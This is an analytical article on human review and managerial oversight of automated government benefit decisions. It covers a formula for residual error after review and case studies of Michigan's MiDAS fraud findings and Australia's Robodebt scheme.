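# Human Review and Managerial Oversight of Automated Government Decisions

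## Human review, operational risk and how to tell whether review works

In human review of automated government decisions, an official checks what software has produced about a person, usually before a public body acts on it. Governments use such software to calculate benefit entitlements, flag suspected fraud and choose which families a child-protection team should investigate. Some programs apply legal rules written as code to an applicant's data, and others calculate a score from past cases. Here, an automated decision means any decision about a person or case that software makes, or influences through a score, flag or recommendation. The definition is this broad because agencies often describe their software as support for staff, but a recommendation that staff nearly always accept has much the same effect as a decision.

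Lawmakers and agencies rely heavily on human review as a safeguard, but adding a reviewer does not by itself make decisions more accurate. Reviewers miss errors and sometimes change correct results to wrong ones, so whether review helps depends on how often each happens.

### One decision, from data to letter

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, a tool that caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use to assess who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a business rule engine that holds the conditions in welfare law as coded rules and applies them to an applicant's data. Legal experts check the coded rules against the law.

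Suppose a resident applies for benefits after a partner has moved out. The software checks government records, including the population register and Suwinet, the network through which Dutch agencies share data on work and income. The register still lists the partner at the address. Avola applies every rule correctly to the outdated household data and recommends a refusal. A caseworker reads the recommendation and decides, and the municipality sends a letter. The case is invented, but ombudsman staff who took part in the study raised out-of-date records as a weak point.

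The caseworker is the first person who can stop the refusal. This is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must look at the case, and can change the result, before it takes effect. Replacing the software's result with another is called an override. In this municipality an override may burden the caseworker, because quality-assurance staff check whether departures from Avola's recommendation are justified. A participant from a civil society organisation suspected that time pressure and the duty to write a justification push caseworkers towards agreeing. De Troya and colleagues describe no similar check on a caseworker who agrees with a wrong recommendation. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers have tested in experiments. This bias may be stronger with a tool like Avola, because staff can easily believe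 that software which merely applies the law cannot make mistakes.

Managerial oversight is control of the whole process by the people who run it, through approvals, sampling, monitoring, escalation and the power to stop the system. Avola's product owner commissions the tool and manages its upkeep, and the aldermen, who are the municipality's political executives, approve it before use. None of them will read this resident's file, but they could notice that forty refusals in a month share the same stale-register fault if somebody counts them. De Troya and colleagues found a gap in this oversight. Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the municipality's own rights assessment recorded that nobody tracked error metrics. The assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

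A compliance officer checks whether the process complies with the law. For Avola, the natural times to do this are during the data-protection and fundamental-rights assessments and, later, whenever the rules change. Much of this work is validation, which means checking that a system or a single result is fit for its purpose, lawful and supported by evidence. The fundamental-rights assessment mentioned "legal tests" before launch but did not describe them, so an outsider could not tell what the municipality had validated.

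An auditor, usually the last to examine a decision, needs an audit trail, which is a set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct the decision from the inputs, the rules, the software version, and the reviewer's action and reasons. An explanation is narrower and covers only why the system produced its result, for example by listing the factors that raised or lowered a score. In the resident's case, an explanation could truthfully give household composition as the reason for refusal without showing that the register was out of date. To find that error, an auditor would have to compare the trail with outside evidence.

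De Troya and colleagues worked with eight participants and mapped what could go wrong. They did not count wrongful refusals, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment they read. The study is good evidence about who can intervene and what they can see, but it does not show how often anyone intervenes.

### What a public body stands to lose

Risk managers would class the resident's refusal as operational risk. The standard definition, from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application* (2023), is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It covers legal risk, including fines, penalties and private settlements, but not strategic or reputational risk. Because the definition exists to let regulators calculate how much capital a bank must hold, "loss" means loss to the bank.

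Some of a public body's losses fit the bank definition of operational risk. Suppose software wrongly concludes that a claimant was overpaid, and the agency demands the money back. When the error comes to light, the agency has to cancel the debt, refund what it collected, pay staff to reopen files and perhaps pay for lawyers and settlements. The claimant may by then have missed rent or borrowed to pay a debt that never existed. Under the bank definition, that harm counts only once it becomes a legal claim, and many people never bring one. For government decisions, operational risk therefore has to include harm to the people those decisions are about, whether or not they sue.

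SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, shows how states may respond when the law penalises them for payment errors but not for households' loss of food assistance. The federal agriculture department (USDA, 2026) put the programme's national payment error rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, counting overpayments and underpayments together as a share of benefit dollars. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that, under a 2025 budget law, states with error rates at or above 6% will have to pay part of the benefit bill from October 2027, starting at 5% of their SNAP spending. For some states that means hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. States can try to avoid the charge by checking payments better, but some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme, which would also protect their budgets at the expense of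 households that lose food assistance.

### Before, during and after

SNAP also shows how much the timing of a check matters. In preauthorization review, an experienced staff member checks a case after the caseworker's preliminary decision but before any money goes out. These checks can be very short, and Chohlas-Wood cites one state where reviewers spent under five minutes per case when they looked only for errors in earned and unearned income.

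The quality-control review comes after payment and is far more thorough. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of cases, re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. According to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*, a news report on the 2025 figures, states review about 50,000 cases a year and the federal department re-reviews roughly half of them. Agencies then repay underpayments and recoup overpayments, so a household that was overpaid through no fault of its own still owes the money back.

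Monitoring while the system runs lies between the two. Someone watches refusal rates, complaints, overrides and shifts in the data, and intervenes when a figure changes. The literature often classifies these forms of oversight by the person's position relative to the decision loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts a human "in the loop" to approve each decision, "on the loop" to watch and step in on exceptions, or "over the loop" to set objectives and review aggregate performance. It describes in-the-loop control as the strongest but slowest form, prone to rubber-stamping when volume is high, and over-the-loop control as able to handle high volume but slow to detect individual harm.

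Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose keeping a person in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses and on the loop for low-risk ones. They list financial fraud detection among the uses suited to on-the-loop monitoring. That may be reasonable when a bank delays a card payment for an hour, but fraud detection is much more dangerous when a welfare agency's accusation can stop a household's income.

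Researchers disagree about whether the caseworker provides oversight. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a person who takes part in every decision is part of the process being controlled, and that oversight requires someone outside that process with the authority to change or withdraw it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, take a broader view. They describe a real-time layer that corrects single outputs, a systemic layer that recalibrates or redesigns the system, and a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties, and they allow one person to hold roles in several layers. Under both accounts the caseworker still needs supervision, so the difference matters less in practice than it might seem. It is still a reason to keep "human-in-the-loop review" and "managerial oversight" as separate terms, because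 an agency can have plenty of one and almost none of the other.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) instead examine the conditions reviewers work under: their options, the data they see, the time they get and the liability they carry. Good conditions make effective review more plausible, but checking them is no substitute for counting wrong decisions.

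### Four outcomes and one formula

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a usable scheme for such a count. It comes from work on software that reads invoices and bank statements, and it carries over to benefits without much change. Apart from the uneventful case in which a reviewer confirms a correct result, a review can end in four ways:

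- the reviewer finds an error and corrects it;
- the reviewer accepts an error;
- the reviewer changes a correct result to a wrong one;
- the reviewer cannot settle the case and escalates it.

Let *e* be the software's error rate, meaning the share of its results that are wrong. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those errors that reviewers find and correct. Let *f* be the rate at which reviewers spoil correct results. Escalated cases count according to how they finally end. Of all decisions, a share *e*(1 − *d*) started wrong and stayed wrong, and a share (1 − *e*)*f* started right and became wrong. Together they make up the residual error, the share of decisions still wrong after review:

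residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Now take 10,000 decisions and a spoiling rate of 2%. The figures are illustrative.

| Software error rate and detection rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Correct results spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *e* = 10%, *d* = 60% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| *e* = 10%, *d* = 15% | 1,000 | 850 | 180 | 1,030 |
| *e* = 1%, *d* = 100% | 100 | 0 | 198 | 198 |

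With a 60% detection rate, review removes only 42% of the errors. With a 15% detection rate, the agency pays for 10,000 reviews and ends up with 30 more wrong decisions than it would have without review.

Review breaks even when the errors it corrects equal the errors it adds, or *ed* = (1 − *e*)*f*. The break-even detection rate is therefore *d* = *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. This is 18% for the system with a 10% error rate and 198% for the system with a 1% error rate, which no reviewer can reach. Even a reviewer who caught all 100 of the second system's errors would spoil 198 of its 9,900 correct results. With *f* at 2%, blanket review cannot lower the error count of any system whose error rate is below about 1.96%. A reviewer who reduced errors in an older, less accurate system can therefore increase them in its more accurate replacement, even if *d* and *f* stay the same.

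One solution is to review fewer cases and choose them well. Suppose a filter picks 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions made by the 1% system, and those contain 60 of its 100 errors. The error rate among the reviewed cases is then 6%, and the break-even detection rate falls to about 31%. A reviewer with *d* at 60% corrects 36 errors and wrongly changes about 19 correct results, so the total number of errors drops from 100 to roughly 83. This modest gain depends on how well the filter selects cases that contain errors.

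The two reviewer rates also involve a trade-off, since a reviewer who flags results more readily catches more errors but raises more false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that without a limit on false alarms or a penalty for them, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. In its model, the checker sees noisy evidence and raises an alarm when that evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both detection and false alarms, whereas better evidence, more skill or more inspection steps increase detection at a given false-alarm rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell errors from correct results and how readily they call something an error.

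The model can be applied to the example by treating each false alarm as a spoiled result. Suppose a manager tells the reviewer who detects 60% of errors at a 2% spoiling rate to be more suspicious. If the spoiling rate rises to 5% with no change in skill, detection rises to about 75%, but the error count also rises, from 580 to about 700. An agency that reported only the detection rate would record this as an improvement.

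Some errors cannot be detected from the case file. In a simulation of SNAP checks, Chohlas-Wood assumes that software reading the case documents could flag a wage that a caseworker mistyped but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Checking these flags alone brings 19 of 27 high-error jurisdictions below the 6% threshold, and combining them with risk scores and ordinary checks brings 26 below it. These results depend on assumed success rates of 80% for checking a flagged error and 50% for searching an unflagged part of a case. False flags take up reviewers' time in the simulation but never cause a correct payment to become wrong, so *f* is in effect zero. The results are useful for comparing ways to deploy staff, but they do not show how many errors real reviewers would remove.

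### When errors differ in cost

Counting every error equally is often a bad simplification, because it treats a household wrongly refused food assistance the same as one paid $60 too much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes weighting missed errors and false alarms by the harm each does. Its experiments concern AI systems that check other AI systems' work, so its error rates don't apply to caseworkers, but the same weighting method does. Per 1,000 items, half of them flawed, giving the checker a detailed record of how the work was done cut missed errors from 7 to 0 but raised false alarms from 195 to 300. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

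Weighting errors by the harm they do can also justify reviewing a very accurate system. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a spoiled result, the break-even detection rate for the 1% system falls from 198% to about 40%. Review still increases the number of wrong decisions, but it may reduce total harm. Choosing the weights is as much a political decision as a technical one. SNAP's error rate, for example, counts a dollar underpaid to a poor household the same as a dollar overpaid.

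Escalation can also burden applicants. Managers interviewed by Salgado-Criado described banks that ask loan applicants for more documents when a case looks doubtful, which shifts the burden of proof to the customer. Chohlas-Wood warns that in SNAP, a mistaken flag could likewise delay an approval or lead to a demand for more paperwork. If a family then abandons its application, the mistake may never be counted.

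### Two kinds of reported reduction

Claims that human review "reduces risk" rest on two very different kinds of evidence: interviews in which managers say that oversight lowers risk, and studies that compare decisions made with and without review against a known right answer.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that people, even without training, significantly reduced the false positive errors of commercial face recognition software, cases in which the software had wrongly matched two people. Their success varied significantly between algorithms, even those with similar error rates. The detection rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the system, and an agency that changes its software cannot assume that the old rate still holds. The result also does not transfer easily to benefits decisions, because a person comparing two faces has the relevant evidence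 on the screen, whereas the caseworker with the stale register entry does not.

The interview studies come from business, mostly from finance. McGee (2024), in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine UK financial firms in the summer of 2023. One firm had avoided AI altogether. The firms that used it relied on a person in the loop or on audits of its output as a first line of defence, and participants saw human involvement as the most comprehensive way to reduce AI risk. One investment manager said that "ultimately the override catches it as it happens", but was also among four participants who acknowledged that convincing but wrong outputs can fool people. The firms that had adapted their risk frameworks for AI had no quantified measures for assessing its risks.

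Salgado-Criado interviewed ten managers in Spain, from airlines, hotels, banks and retailers, and added a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist for comparison. Every organisation gave oversight to a human, mainly so that someone would be accountable for what the system does. That is a good reason to appoint an overseer, but it doesn't show that the overseer catches errors. The managers also described scrutinising a system closely when it is new, then moving to aggregate checks as it proves reliable, when over-reliance becomes the danger. Analysts were often judged on business results.

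Neither study can show how large the effect of oversight is, and neither was designed to. McGee notes that the sample was small, that no participant worked in a risk team and that firms may have held back on sensitive subjects. Salgado-Criado presents the work as a source of hypotheses. Larger samples would not solve the basic problem, which is that interviewees mostly see the errors that somebody caught. An accepted error goes unnoticed until a customer complains, and some are never discovered. For example, Salgado-Criado points out that a firm cannot readily check whether an applicant it rejected would have done well.

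Overrides are easy to see, but they are a misleading measure of whether review works. In the worked example, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors makes 780 overrides, of which 600 are right. The reviewer who catches 15% makes 330, and more than half are wrong. A manager looking at either log would see staff regularly disagreeing with the software and could sincerely report that the control works.

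To tell the two apart, an agency needs a random sample of cases in which independent staff have established the right answer from fresh evidence. SNAP's quality-control reviews do this for issued payments, and so measure a version of residual error in dollars. To separate *e*, *d* and *f*, the agency also needs a record of what the software produced before human review.

Without such a sample, outsiders often use the reversal rate, the share of issued decisions overturned on later review or appeal. Reversal rates are available for Michigan's unemployment fraud findings, both with and without an investigator. All reversal rates need careful reading because people who never appeal aren't counted, and because some published rates are calculated as a share of re-examined cases rather than of all the decisions the agency issued.

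## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: findings with and without an investigator

Michigan's figures come from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in October 2013. MiDAS processed ordinary claims, but it also searched benefit recipients' records for signs of fraud, decided whether they had committed it and began collecting the money. The agency turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and over the next two years re-examined more than 62,000 fraud findings made while they were running. The software had made some of these findings alone, while others had gone to an investigator, so comparing the two reversal rates seems to test what an investigator adds.

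### From a flag to a seized tax refund

The fullest account of how MiDAS worked is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants. The agency wrote the decision rules, which it called logic trees, and FAST Enterprises, a contractor, coded them. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it issued a questionnaire. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. The software had no way of determining intent, but if no answer arrived in time, the logic tree treated the claimant as having lied on purpose. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant indicated that the mistake was innocent.

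Many of these questionnaires concerned benefits that had ended months or years earlier. One plaintiff stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. Her questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, and she said she never noticed it. Two others said theirs went to their old addresses.

MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. The claimant then owed the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If 30 days passed without an appeal, the system sent a demand for payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. The agency could also garnish wages, taking the debt out of a person's pay.

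Some of the discrepancies arose because the agency averaged wages. Entitlement depends on what a person earned in each week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. Without a weekly breakdown, the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual income. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings while drawing benefits for the other eight. The average over 13 weeks is $500 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden $500 in every week on benefits. The agency's notice to one plaintiff listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The overpayment came to $4,706, and the fourfold penalty raised the debt to more than $23,000.

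Government Technology reported another suspected cause, a fault in moving data from a 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. Agency officials would neither confirm nor deny it.

### Where the investigator came in

The agency has said that the computer started the second group of cases, which were then "referred to an investigator for further review or action". It did not explain what triggered a referral. A referral did not guarantee fresh judgement, because staff who decided fraud cases could apply the same logic trees as the software. According to the U.S. District Court, those rules required a fraud finding against a claimant who had not answered, whether staff or the software applied them.

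The system's log showed the word "batch" beside each step MiDAS took and an employee's name beside the others. In several of the plaintiffs' cases, an employee opened the file and "batch" later moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed", sometimes within seconds. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided one of these cases, although the log showed "batch" beside each of those status changes, which happened between eight in the evening and one in the morning. It was therefore unclear even to the agency which findings were the computer's and which were an investigator's.

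CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised on the project, had suggested a different design in which MiDAS would recommend a decision, an examiner would review it, and any examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. The agency chose automatic decisions instead. Under CSG's design, a person would have reviewed every case, but as with the Dutch municipality's checks on Avola, examiners' decisions would have been checked only when they disagreed with the system. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and it recommended spreading wages when better evidence was missing.

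### Four reversal rates

The agency published its full results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. It had reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. Staff checked whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had tried to commit fraud. They reversed the fraud finding in 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Those rates imply about 34,200 and 9,900 reversals, which fits the total of about 44,000, or 70%, in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

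Two other rates had appeared before then and still circulate.

| Published | Findings | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| December 2016 | First batch, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Some staff involvement, interim count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The best-known reversal rate, 93%, is based on 20,965 findings overturned and 1,462 upheld (Associated Press, 2017). If all of these cases are among the 40,195 in the August total, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768, and 85% overall.

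That reading is plausible, but the agency's own counts changed. In February 2017, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with legislature in continuing efforts* that the computer had decided about 22,000 cases and that staff had some involvement in about 28,000. By August, the total had grown by more than 12,000, while the number with staff involvement had fallen by more than 5,000. The agency must have added cases or counted them differently, and it may have moved some from one group to the other.

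The 93% error rate applies only to the first batch. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, applies it to the whole period and adds that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. But 40,000 was the agency's early 2017 estimate of how many people had cases under review, including people whose findings it later upheld.

The 47.5% rate was an interim figure for the cases with staff involvement, based on 6,872 reversals out of 14,454. The final rate for that group was slightly lower.

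### Why the findings fell

The May release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, also listed the reasons for those 6,872 reversals:

- 72% rested on wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed;
- in 15% the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information;
- in 7.5% it already held information that had arrived after the original decision;
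- in 5% it found no overpayment at all;
- in the remaining 0.5% the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

Nearly 5,000 of these findings rested on averaged wages, even though an employee had taken some part in each case. More careful investigators would not have solved this, because those who averaged wages were correctly following agency policy. Only the managers who set the policy could withdraw it. The agency reversed about 1,900 of the other 9,500 findings, or 20%. That is still a poor record for fraud accusations, but it is less than half the headline rate.

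A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. In averaging cases the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which the agency often had trouble getting. Some people who had worked while claiming may therefore have had their findings reversed for lack of proof. In August the agency added that in most reversals the person had received benefits without being entitled to them but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the May list, in which averaging accounted for nearly three-quarters of reversals, unless the computer-resolved cases were very different or the two categories overlap. The agency did not publish a breakdown that would resolve the discrepancy.

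A claimant who was overpaid $1,000 by mistake might have to repay $1,000, but a fraud finding with a fourfold penalty would raise the total to $5,000. If the agency's account is right, MiDAS was much better at detecting overpayments than the reversal rates suggest, but very bad at determining intent, on which the penalty depended.

### Did investigators halve the error rate?

The gap between 85% and 44% is 41 percentage points, or 48% in relative terms. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the gap does not show that sending a case to an investigator roughly halved the chance of a wrong finding.

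In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency said that the cases handled by staff had included contact with the claimant. A claimant who replies may admit to something or supply pay slips. If the questionnaire went to an old address, the claimant does not reply, and the logic tree returns a finding of fraud. The computer's group probably held more cases without a reply, and findings based on a missing reply are easy to overturn. Some or all of the difference in how often the two groups' findings were overturned may therefore have existed before any investigator opened a file.

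The 44% figure also leaves out the investigators' successes, because the review covered only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. If an investigator saw that a flag was wrong and dropped it, the case was not counted. The figure is therefore a rate among only the flags that investigators let through.

A rough calculation shows how many dismissed flags could be missing from these figures. It assumes that 15% of the flags in both groups were true fraud, the share of the computer's findings that survived review, and that investigators never dropped a true case. Out of every 100 flags they received, 15 would then have been true and 85 false. If true cases made up 56% of the findings that remained, only about 12 false flags got through. Investigators would have dismissed the other 73, or 86% of the false flags. If they had also wrongly dropped a fifth of the true cases, they would have dismissed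 89% of the false flags.

The result depends heavily on the starting share, as the table shows. It also assumes that the review reversed every false fraud finding and no true ones.

| True fraud among flags sent to investigators | Flags they would have received | False flags they would have dismissed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 84,300 | 86% |
| 30% | 42,200 | 66% |
| 40% | 31,600 | 48% |
| 56% | 22,589 | none |

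The same 44% could result whether investigators caught most of the false accusations or none of them. Knowing how many flags the agency sent to investigators would largely settle which happened, but the 2017 releases don't include that number. They give neither the software's error rate on those cases nor the detection rate, both of which are terms in the residual-error formula.

The comparison also leaves out people who appealed. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, and these may have been weaker than the rest. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes to the state auditor a finding that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud determination. The agency did not say how many of the appealed cases had involved an investigator, so leaving them out could have widened or narrowed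 the gap. The reviewers also worked for the agency whose decisions they were judging. They had reviewed much of the computer's group in 2016 and most of the investigators' group in 2017, and their standards may have shifted in between.

About 9,900 fraud findings that had gone to an investigator failed the agency's later review. Even if investigators caught some errors, their involvement was not enough to make an accusation of fraud reliable. This result doesn't depend on the comparison with findings made without an investigator.

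### Switching it off

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that nobody acted on his advice. The 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that the record does not establish which director he told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, received updates on the project every week or two and could approve changes, but testified that she had not known of any problems with the system. She ordered the automatic decisions stopped around August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

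Employees who handled the findings later had no means of questioning them. The head of overpayment collection had no power to halt collection. Staff in the bankruptcy unit assembled files that the state's attorney general could use to oppose the cancellation of a claimant's debt, but no procedure required the staff to check whether the fraud finding was valid. Tens of thousands of cases passed through these units. If managers had compared even a few hundred findings with weekly pay records, they would probably have found the averaging fault long before the summer of 2015.

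In September 2015, a Labor Department official warned that an automated system may not make fraud determinations and that claimants must first have a chance to rebut an allegation. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation that November, after the agency had stopped making automated fraud determinations.

Michigan's agency then kept using MiDAS, but trained staff had to investigate and decide every fraud case, and the state later banned findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. A federal settlement, which the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), also requires the agency to obtain wage records that it can tie to particular weeks, send findings by post as well as by email, and hold off collection while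 an appeal is pending. The wage-record requirement directly addresses the largest known cause of reversals among cases involving staff, which requiring human review alone would not have fixed.

No new error rate accompanied these changes. The agency reported that administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers appeals of every kind. It can't show whether fraud findings became more accurate once staff made all of them.

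### Refunds, lawsuits and a new system

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The first batch of reviews had overturned 20,965 findings but produced refunds for only 2,571 people, totaling $5.4 million. In the May count, only 13% of reversed cases led to a refund. In many cases the agency had never collected the penalty. Even so, Michigan Public's *State review* reported that penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

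Refunds could not repair all the harm to claimants, some of whom lost homes, cars and credit ratings, according to Carr. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement in *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency* for about 3,000 people, nearly nine years after the case began.

The five claimants in the federal lawsuit had less success against the officials. The judge refused to let them sue on behalf of a larger class and dismissed one of them. In 2023 an appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw) that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune. The remaining four claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated the Constitution. Claims against two contractors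 were then still pending.

MiDAS continued to make mistakes about fraud, but later auditors found errors that favoured claimants. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reported more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, auditors found that the agency had programmed the software incorrectly and set penalties too low 49.4% of the time. In 84% of a sample of 25 misrepresentation cases, it had miscalculated the penalty or failed to impose one. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) replied that these shortcomings were more than three years old and blamed its ageing computer system for many of its difficulties.

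The agency had by then hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS. The tax side of the new system, MiUI, opened in February 2026, and the full launch followed on 9 November. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that MiWAM, the web portal claimants used to deal with the agency, is now permanently offline. Briscoe (2026) explains in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that the state wants to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. The agency also advertises "robust anti-fraud capabilities", but there are no public figures yet on how many flags they raise or how many of those flags staff dismiss.

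The agency has warned that some claimants may receive a notice during the changeover that they certified late for benefits, because the old system was down or because MiUI expects certification every week instead of every two weeks. It has asked them to answer any fact-finding questionnaire promptly. It has promised to review each case individually and expects to find that most of these claimants were not late or had good cause.

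## Robodebt and automatic benefit cancellations: failures of management control in Australia

Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with their tax records and demanded money back when the two did not match. The scheme was unlawful. Between 2022 and 2024, a separate Australian system unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 job seekers. As with Michigan's averaged wages, a caseworker checking one file at a time could not have fixed either problem, because managers controlled the rule, the legal advice and the software.

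### From half a year's wages to a debt

The Department of Human Services (now Services Australia), which paid benefits, had a record of what each recipient reported earning in each fortnight on benefits. It also had a tax office figure for each person's annual pay. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the software divided the annual pay by 26 and compared that average with the earnings reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the recipient to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment from those who could not.

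Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, a total of A$26,000. She then loses the job and truthfully reports no earnings for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Averaging spreads her pay over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a simplified version of the real income test, she is told to repay A$6,500 that she was entitled to keep. The average also understates her pay in the first half of the year, but she drew no benefits then, so this does not reduce the false debt.

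Michigan's agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages, but a full year leaves more time for a job to start or stop.

Before 2015, a compliance officer investigated each discrepancy that the department chose to pursue and could ask the employer for payroll records. Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group that has reproduced passages from the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, puts the number of files reviewed at about 20,000 a year. Robodebt removed the officer and the enquiries to employers. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, and because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, some needed payslips more than five years old.

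The Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. This is right if the human makes enquiries, but an officer who only approved the averaged figure would have confirmed the shop worker's debt just as the software did. Later internal legal advice relied on what the Royal Commission called "an extraordinary assumption", that a debt produced by averaging also showed that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, which was grounds for an added penalty.

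### Who knew about the legal problem

Human Services described the main features of the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the minute did not identify the law as an obstacle. Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations because nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. Her colleague Jason Ryman, a director, shared these reservations but felt he had too little time to hold the proposal back (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

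In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that the department passed on this advice at the time, although the department raised its concerns with Human Services in early 2015. Human Services sought legal advice three times that year but, according to the broadcaster SBS, never asked directly whether averaging was lawful. A witness named Brown told the Royal Commission that he had thought it unnecessary to consult the Australian Government Solicitor in 2014. He believed that the internal advice was decisive and that the government's usual checks should have ended the proposal.

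Those checks depended on what officials wrote down. On 25 March 2015, a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a submission that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, was central to drafting it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the submission was being prepared.

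By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of averaging. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began an inquiry. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff that month. The Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal from the one the government adopted. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the scheme resumed.

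The anti-corruption investigation found that Wilson, too, had engaged in corrupt conduct, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It concluded that the other four people the Royal Commission had referred, including Scott Morrison, the Social Services minister in 2015, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

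The Ombudsman stood outside the process, as Salgado-Criado thinks an overseer should, but that independence did not help while officials were supplying false information.

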